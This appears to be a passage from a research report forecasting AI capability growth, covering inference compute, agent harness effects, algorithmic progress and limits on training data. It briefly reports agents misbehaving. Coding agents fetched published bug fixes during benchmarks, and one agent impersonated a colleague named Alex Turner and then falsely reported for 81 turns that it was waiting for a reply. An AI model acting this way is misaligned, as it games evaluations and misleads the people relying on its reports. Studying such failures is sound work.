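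Developers can still make limited gains by spending more on inference compute. If the best agents cost 3% as much as a person on a typical task, spending could rise about 33-fold before they lost their price advantage. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a 20-fold larger budget made the time horizon seven times as long. At that rate, a 33-fold increase would add a little over three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. The gain would be smaller on tasks that are harder to check. Developers can make this gain quickly or slowly, but only once for a given model and price.

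Chip supply limits how fast inference compute per task can grow. If installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and customers run twice as many tasks each year, the average compute per task can rise only 25% a year, before any gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* expects that, if current trends continue, a shortage will raise the price of the best models and ordinary users will move to smaller ones. A company can still use thousands of times the average compute on a single famous problem, so record results could improve faster than the results most customers can afford.

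A forecast should therefore specify a budget as well as a success rate. "An 80% horizon of 40 hours by the end of 2028" might come true at any price, but reaching that horizon at no more than the cost of a skilled person could take a year or more longer. Predictions about work should use the version with the cost limit. The version without it should still fix the token budget, because otherwise an evaluator could make progress look faster than it is by spending more each year.

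## Adding the gains from tools and agent software

The same model can score very differently depending on the agent software around it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of puzzle games with one agent program and 99.9% with another. In other tests, elaborate software made no measurable difference. A forecaster needs to know when software matters and how much of its effect is already included in the past trend.

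### The agent loop

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares agent software on medical tasks, defines such software as three procedures that control what the model sees, how the software carries out the model's actions and when the work ends. In the payroll repair, the software put the files and error messages into the context window, applied the model's changes and stopped once the tests passed or the budget ran out. Agent software can also save notes for later turns.

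Search gives a model facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training, but on a benchmark it can also give the model the answer. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), coding agents had web access, and 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix for the bug. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

Models can check their work by running code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. Models can also store notes to keep information beyond what fits in the context window. When the history gets too long, the software can delete the oldest part or have the model summarise it, which developers call compaction.

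Parallel agents can check each other as well as divide the work. In Triframe, one of METR's standard programs, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, other copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The software carries out only the highest-rated action.

### How errors add up, and how agents can repair them

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the task, an agent completes n steps with probability pⁿ. This gives the earlier figures for 100 steps, 37% at 99% reliability and 90% at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to find the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

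H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% success rate, the task length H is 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can do, so going from 99% to 99.5% has this effect even though it raises the score on a test of single steps by only half a percentage point. This also makes progress on a particular job look sudden. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* gives the example of booking a hotel in 20 steps, where raising reliability from 90% to 99% per step takes the success rate from about 10% to about 80%.

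Real agents can notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do any harm, the chance of success becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

The table assumes 99% reliability per step.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

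If an agent fixes nine out of ten of its errors, the result is as good as if it had made a tenth as many. Agents do so well at programming partly because a failed test reveals an error immediately, so the agent can fix it. But fixing errors takes extra steps, and some errors, such as paying the wrong person, are hard to undo.

In failed runs, agents often overlook evidence of their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it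 was waiting for a reply. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct their mistakes and succeed.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls it a useful null model but not a confirmed law, because runs tend either to go well or to fail completely. METR's results also fit the assumption poorly. With a constant error rate, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was roughly a tenth, which suggests that failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If so, better software would help most by fixing what goes wrong in those tasks.

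### The same model in different software

The largest recent difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two programs, the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction.

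| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

At equal effort, the software adds 36 percentage points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting, and it lowers the cost. The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% mixes the two effort levels.

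OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this can happen, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so much of the gain probably comes from removing a handicap, which developers can do only once.

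Coding agents show much smaller differences. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial products with METR's own simpler programs, resampling the results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a basic loop called ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly ahead. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe in only 14.5%. The products may have been at a disadvantage because developers design them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

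Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool and doesn't manage its context. They also reran the same combinations unchanged, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the software reversed the result of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the software unchanged. Changing the model reversed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

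There were exceptions, which depended on the model. OpenCode trailed the other programs by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't let the model continue answers that had hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. The choice of software often affected cost more than success, and for one model the most expensive program cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

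Other studies find larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with standard software and 55.4% with Claude Code. Some gaps like this may be noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the software moved one model's score by 27 points, but the test had only 15 tasks, so the noise in a single trial was about 13 points.

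In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered his predictions in advance and gave five models three attempts at each question, which makes noise a less likely explanation for his results. Changing the agent software changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by up to 28 points on the harder questions. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on software, but the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured designs on those questions. One of those designs uses separate agents to plan, act and rate the actions. If it used more tokens, part of its gain came from inference compute.

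The results suggest that agent software helps a lot when it gives the model something it was missing, such as its earlier reasoning. Once an agent has the basics, more software often adds little to coding scores. It may still help with other work, so the coding results don't show that every agent already has good software.

### Has the software been getting better?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that changing the agent software sometimes gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. By their estimate of how fast prices fall, that saving equals about two years of progress in models. But a large difference between two programs doesn't show that software improves every year, and they had too little data over time to say whether it had improved. Some of the specialised programs may also suit their benchmarks too closely.

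AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the gain from agent software over time. In late 2024, the best outside software raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over a minimal program. The gap later showed signs of narrowing, although AISI couldn't rule out that the benchmark was saturating or that developers were slow to adapt their agent software to new models.

More recent coding results also suggest that agent software has improved slowly. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, and it came within one task of its normal score on 45 hard tasks. They also cite a study that ran 35 consecutive releases of one program with the same model and found no significant gain, while token use nearly doubled.

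Models improved greatly over a similar period while the agent software stayed the same. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that the score in mini-SWE-agent rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The developers' own best software added only about 2 to 4 points for Claude and Gemini models of the same generation. The coding trend would therefore probably lose little if agent software stopped improving.

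### Computer use: finished tasks and partial credit

Most office work doesn't come with a test that catches mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that agents carry out on a desktop computer. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent fills in an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, and has to change its plan when a new email arrives halfway through.

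Full completion is the share of tasks the agent gets entirely right. Partial credit is the average share of points the agent earns, from about 27 checkpoints per task.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Opus 4.8 earned an average of 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't finish. That may represent real progress, but an employer can't submit a partly finished expense claim. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints in a task, it would finish only a quarter of its tasks. A forecast about automating work should therefore use full completion. Partial credit is more useful for detecting early improvement, when hardly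 any agents finish the tasks.

Agents also completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model shown in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing them. They also guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks.

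By August, a new model had made little difference. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its developers' largest model fully completed 21.2% of tasks and earned 53.3% partial credit. OpenAI has since released Astra and, in *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the best computer-use model in the world, so the June scores may understate what agents can do now. Scores are also comparable only if they cover the same tasks, and *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results for a subset of 82.

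### Avoiding double counting

The trend already includes past gains from agent software, just as it includes those from RL and inference compute. Software gains are especially easy to count twice because developers now train models to use the software. They reward a model for completing tasks with tools, and the next model scores higher even when it runs in a simple program. The gain appears to come from the model, although part of it started as an improvement in software. This gain may also explain some of the speed-up since 2024, which did not appear on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows no external tools.

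Press coverage of Astra shows the opposite mistake, treating a software gain as progress in the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used the Provider Adapter, while Sol used the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still remarkable but 37 points less than the gain in the repeated comparison.

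To avoid both mistakes, a forecaster should keep the software fixed when measuring progress in models, and keep the model and token budget fixed when measuring software. The forecaster should add a software gain only if the results behind the trend didn't already include it. The gain should then raise the whole line once, without making it steeper. If new software were worth 5 ECI points, a forecast for 2030 would rise by 5 points in total, not by 5 each year. Once developers train the same ability into new models, those models' scores include the gain, so the forecaster has to stop adding it separately.

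Justifying a steeper line would take evidence that software is improving faster than it did during the period used for the trend, but the coding results suggest it is improving more slowly. The baseline should therefore stay at 15 ECI points a year, with nothing added for tools or agent software.

Forecasts of what people can do with AI may need a one-time adjustment. AISI tests models in a simple program with a token limit so that it can compare them, and acknowledges that this understates what they could do with better software. The size of the adjustment has to be measured by testing the same model on the kind of work being forecast, because a gain on puzzle games is weak evidence of a gain on work such as processing expense claims.

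## Estimating the contribution of new algorithms

Better methods let a developer match last year's performance with less training compute, or train a better model with the same compute. Most published estimates of algorithmic progress measure the reduction in compute, but forecasting capability requires an estimate of the gain in performance.

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, by measuring how much capability has risen and subtracting what the growth in compute would explain. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling the remainder algorithmic progress is misleading, because much of it comes from better training data.

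### Turning a gain in performance into a saving in compute

Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, also related a model's capability S to its training compute C:

S = k ln C + b.

Here k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with a single recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Calculating b for the leading models then showed that it rose by 0.297 a year.

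With compute fixed, capability therefore rises by 0.297 units a year, or about 7 points on the published ECI. To keep capability fixed instead, a developer can divide compute by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

"Seven points a year" and "six times a year" thus describe the same progress, which accounts for slightly more than half of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports a similar figure from Whitfill and colleagues for time horizons, 46% of the growth.

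The result depends heavily on which family supplies k.

| Model family | k | Gain at fixed compute, in ECI points a year | Yearly fall in compute for fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 7 | 5-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 6 | 4-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 9 | 20-fold |

When k is small, compute explains less of the rise in capability, so the remainder is larger. The formula divides the remainder by k and takes the exponential, which magnifies the difference. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is a factor of 1 to 50 per year.

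The saving in compute varies fivefold in the table, but the gain in points ranges only from 6 to 9. Forecasters should therefore use the gain in points where they can. Anyone who uses the 20-fold figure also has to use the low k that produced it, which means that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds fewer points.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, reports published estimates that new algorithms improve compute efficiency by 3 to 60 times a year. The low estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others on pretraining from 2012 to 2023. The high estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fitted a line to the most compute-efficient models of 2023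 to 2025 to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability level falls after some model has reached it.

Several estimates from 2026 are lower. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models and separated progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. They found that shared progress was equivalent to 7.5 times the compute between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured a gain of only 1.57 times a year in small models trained with public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, giving most attention to the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, and got about 2.5 times.

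Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher best guess of 10 times a year, which includes post-training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, including post-training | 16- to 60-fold | |
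| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | About 3.5-fold | |
| Patel and Han | Small models, public methods and data | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly inference compute | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Followers can use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, an early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to copy. Followers also know which benchmarks they have to pass and can train for them. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, warns that the concept of effective compute hides this difference between catching up and advancing.

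Estimates also depend on the period they cover. Data that end in 2023 leave out reasoning models, which need roughly a tenth of the training compute for the same performance but use more compute at inference.

Some of the spread is statistical noise. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone gives an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year. Companies with the most compute also tend to have good methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the 2024 estimate up to nine times too fast.

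For the best models, a reasonable working range for algorithmic progress is 3 to 6 times a year, and 10 times is possible if post-training has improved quickly. MIRI's figures are useful instead for estimating how soon smaller developers will match an existing model.

### Effective compute, with and without a slowdown

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold (4.5 × 3). If algorithms improve sixfold, it grows 27-fold. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10.

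The baseline is 15 ECI points a year under either estimate of algorithmic progress, but the split between drivers changes. Compute supplied about 9 of those points if algorithmic progress was threefold, and about 7 if it was sixfold.

The split between compute and algorithms matters once compute growth changes. The table shows what happens if compute growth falls from 4.5-fold to twofold, assuming that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. In the last column, the logarithm of algorithmic progress shrinks by the same proportion as the logarithm of compute growth.

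| Algorithmic progress now | Effective compute now | Compute growth halts at twofold, algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13.5-fold (15 points) | 6-fold (10 points) | 3.3-fold (7 points) |
| 6-fold | 27-fold (15 points) | 12-fold (11 points) | 4.6-fold (7 points) |

Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute makes a difference of three or four points, compared with only one point for whether algorithms improve threefold or sixfold a year.

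### Do better algorithms need more compute?

One reason to expect algorithmic progress to depend on compute is that small tests of new ideas can mislead researchers. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Finding the ones that work therefore takes large experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume this in their model, which is why algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth there.

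Some methods also save more compute for developers who have more of it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that the 2024 paper found between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for changes they couldn't test, they could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold.

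They found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the tokens in its context to one another, which makes it easier to train on large amounts of data. By Epoch AI's reading, its advantage over the LSTM in their experiments grew from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the trend is extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, switching to transformers is equivalent to using 352 times the compute. Better balancing of model size and data, the change associated with Chinchilla, is equivalent to another 3.7 times. The total gain they could reconstruct is 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

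Measured algorithmic progress can therefore continue without any new algorithm. If an innovation's advantage grows roughly as the cube root of training compute, and compute quadruples every year, the advantage grows by about 60% a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate almost the same rate, 63%, when they compare a series of ever-larger modern transformers with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series has a constant twofold advantage. The 63% annual growth would also stop if compute stopped growing.

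Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, from LSTMs trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They also left out reasoning training and didn't run experiments on data. But other work is consistent with their results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the most valuable innovations tended to depend on compute, and that compute-dependent innovations had no effect or made the model slightly worse in small tests. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

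Patel and Han found that, in their small models, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. They think this comparison understates the importance of the designs, because many of them kept large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Without those designs, developers could not have used so much compute.

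Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, and expect frontier progress to slow if compute growth does. Their evidence is less reliable than one would expect from a sample of 809 models. They estimate that compute grew almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. If the true figure is lower, better methods account for more of the improvement.

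*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two models. In the conventional one, capability is A × T, where A is algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme one, algorithms help only while A is smaller than T, so capability stalls at T² if compute stops growing. The best counterargument to the extreme case is that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to grow. With fixed compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

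Small models have improved a great deal. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the benchmark MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, according to Mertens and colleagues. But some of that gain probably came from distillation, which relies on someone else's large training run. The period after GPT-4 is better evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on scale, since capabilities improved faster while the training compute of the leading models hardly grew. Epoch AI thinks better data explains the faster improvement more easily than methods that depend on scale. However, total research compute was still growing, so developers could run more experiments.

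Algorithmic progress therefore seems to depend heavily on compute, but probably not completely. The earlier projection of 10 to 12 ECI points a year after 2028 assumed complete dependence and a fall in research compute growth from fourfold to between 2.5-fold and threefold. If algorithmic progress were threefold and did not depend on compute, the same slowdown would still allow 12 to 13 points a year. A forecast should stay near 10 to 12, with 13 as the optimistic end.

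### A straight line made of S-curves

Like the technologies in Ge and colleagues' model, new approaches tend to follow S-curves, and their combined gains can rise steadily. The invented example below has three approaches, which reach their fastest growth two years apart. Each eventually adds 30 ECI points, most of them within about two years, and no fourth approach follows.

| Year | First approach | Second approach | Third approach | Total gain in points |
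|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

From year 2 to year 5 the total looks like a straight line, although no single approach grows steadily. Progress then slows with very little warning, from almost normal in year 5 to nearly stopped in year 7. If a fourth approach had arrived on schedule, the gain in years 6 and 7 would have stayed at about 15 points.

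History offers some support for this picture. The transformer made large-scale pretraining worthwhile, and RL for reasoning arrived as developers found further pretraining less attractive. Gundlach and colleagues likewise describe algorithmic progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. His current company, which has raised $3 billion, would benefit if he were right.

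Genewein and colleagues attribute most efficiency gains to many small improvements that accumulate, rather than a few large ones. If so, a linear trend doesn't depend on advances arriving at the right times, because the uneven gains from dozens of overlapping improvements average out. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against this for architectures, but they provide little evidence about data, where gradual improvement is more plausible.

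The big advances have come too irregularly to explain a straight line by themselves. Chinchilla came five years after the transformer, and the first reasoning models came two years after that, coinciding with a steeper ECI trend. S-curves help explain why progress can continue after one method matures, but they explain less well why its speed should stay the same.

The steady forecast also depends on researchers continuing to find major innovations. If each is equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, as Epoch AI estimates early reasoning training was, one every 25 months would provide threefold algorithmic progress a year, and one every 15 months would provide sixfold progress. Continual learning could be the next, but nobody knows when it will work or how many points it will add.

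Progress would fall below the linear trend if there were a long gap between innovations, and rise above it if major innovations began to arrive closer together, for instance because AI systems helped to find them. Because these changes show up so late in the total, forecasters should also track the newest approach separately. If each tenfold increase in RL compute starts to add fewer points and nothing else is growing quickly, growth in the ECI is likely to slow, even if its latest record is still on trend.

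## Allowing for data that is harder to get

Extra training compute improves a model less when the model has too little data to learn from. Public human-written text is finite, its owners increasingly restrict access to it, and much skilled work was never recorded in a form that a model could train on. Each problem has its own remedies, and the three problems don't all slow the same kinds of progress.

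### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The paper's 2024 revision moved the median date to 2028. The estimated stock of text grew fivefold because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections such as books and scientific papers. It grew by another factor of two to five because developers can train on the same text several times. The best-known forecast of a data shortage has therefore already failed once, though its revised date has not yet arrived.

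The revised estimate starts with about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and counts four bytes as one token. After allowing for the uncertainty in these figures, Villalobos and colleagues get a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They believe that 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough for training. If 20% is usable and training on it repeatedly triples its value, the effective stock is 510 × 0.2 × 3, or roughly 300 trillion tokens. This matches their headline figure, which has a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

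Epoch AI gave the same range in its 2025 report on AI in 2030. New writing won't change that estimate much, because web text grows by only 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Some languages have far less text than others. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

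The demand follows from the scaling laws. A compute-optimal run, which gets the lowest loss for its compute, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the earlier formula for training compute, C = 6ND, gives the number of tokens:

D = √(20C/6).

For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size projected for the end of 2030, D is about 816 trillion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3 in 2024. The effective stock of 300 trillion is far smaller than D, but it includes only a modest allowance for repetition. Multiplying it by four to allow for more would count repetition twice, so the calculation has to start from the usable unique text, which is 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens, or 51 trillion to 204 trillion.

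### What repetition costs

An epoch is one pass through the training data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much extra epochs help. They trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size for one epoch on 178 billion unique tokens. The first model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

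They then fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. At first, each repetition is worth nearly as much as new text. Later repetitions add less and less, and repetition can't raise D′ above 16 times U.

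The table applies this to the 816 trillion tokens of the 2030 run.

| Usable share of the indexed web | Unique tokens | Passes needed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 204 trillion | 4 | 759 trillion |
| 20% | 102 trillion | 8 | 673 trillion |
| 10% | 51 trillion | 16 | 535 trillion |

The uncertainty about quality thus ranges from four passes over the data, which barely hurt performance, to 16, beyond which Muennighoff and colleagues found that returns diminish extremely fast.

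These losses can be converted into ECI points. A compute-optimal run on 535 trillion fresh tokens would take 8.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the bottom row wastes a little over half the compute. By the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, a tenfold change in effective compute changes ECI by 10 to 13 points. The bottom row would therefore lose 4 or 5 points, the middle row about 2 and the top row less than 1. This assumes that surplus parameters lose value at the same rate as repeated text. In the fit by Muennighoff and colleagues they lose it faster, so the true loss is higher. If the bottom row wasted three-quarters of the compute, it would lose 6 to 8 points.

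*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still treats training on the same data for four epochs as close to lossless. But the largest experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues used 900 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what the 2030 run would need, so applying their formula to that run is a long extrapolation.

The demand for text could also be higher or lower than 816 trillion tokens. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. For the same compute, using five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would exhaust the stock about a year earlier. If RL takes half the compute of the 2030 run, pretraining needs only 577 trillion tokens.

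Developers have several ways to get more out of a fixed stock of text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the model only on English. Developers can also keep enlarging the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could give the equivalent of up to a hundredfold more compute-optimal scaling before performance levels off, though the model would be expensive to run.

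Better training methods might help more. A model that sees the same text too often starts to overfit, memorising the text and getting worse at predicting new text. Weight decay discourages this by pulling parameters towards zero. When *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited models to 200 million tokens but not in compute, the best weight decay for the largest models was 30 times the usual setting. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites work in which strong measures against overfitting, along with combining several separately trained models, kept improving results well after ordinary training had begun to overfit. These experiments show that the usual methods are poorly suited to scarce data, but they used less than a millionth of the text in a 2030 run, so they don't show how much data better methods would save at that scale.

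Images and video would add to the stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that images hold the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and video 1,350 trillion, which they thought too little to prevent a shortage. In 2025, however, Epoch AI thought such data might increase the public stock tenfold or more. Much of the difference comes from how many tokens each counts per second of video. It matters more whether training on video improves a model's reasoning or writing, and Epoch AI was unsure that the benefits would justify scaling it up very far. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold about 2,000 trillion more tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, and rival companies control them.

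### Who may use the text

Website owners can put instructions for crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, in a file called robots.txt. The file has no legal force by itself. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined how these instructions had changed on 14,000 web domains that supplied three widely used training datasets. They counted a domain's text as restricted if the domain completely barred at least one crawler used by AI developers or web archives.

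| Text | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the three datasets | About 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest and most important domains | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among those domains | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Websites' terms of service were stricter, limiting the use of 45% to 55% of all tokens, but Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers ignore them. In the largest domains of one dataset, C4, owners barred OpenAI's crawlers from 26% of the text, but Anthropic's from only 13% and Google's AI crawler from 10%. The headline figures therefore overstate the loss to any single developer.

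Restrictions have probably increased since then, though the recent evidence is weaker. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) cites unnamed surveys in which about 79% of large news sites block AI crawlers. It also reports licensing deals worth about $400 million for News Corp and $60 million a year for Reddit, so developers can still buy some of the blocked text. They can also keep using copies made before the blocks, so blocking mainly deprives them of recent text.

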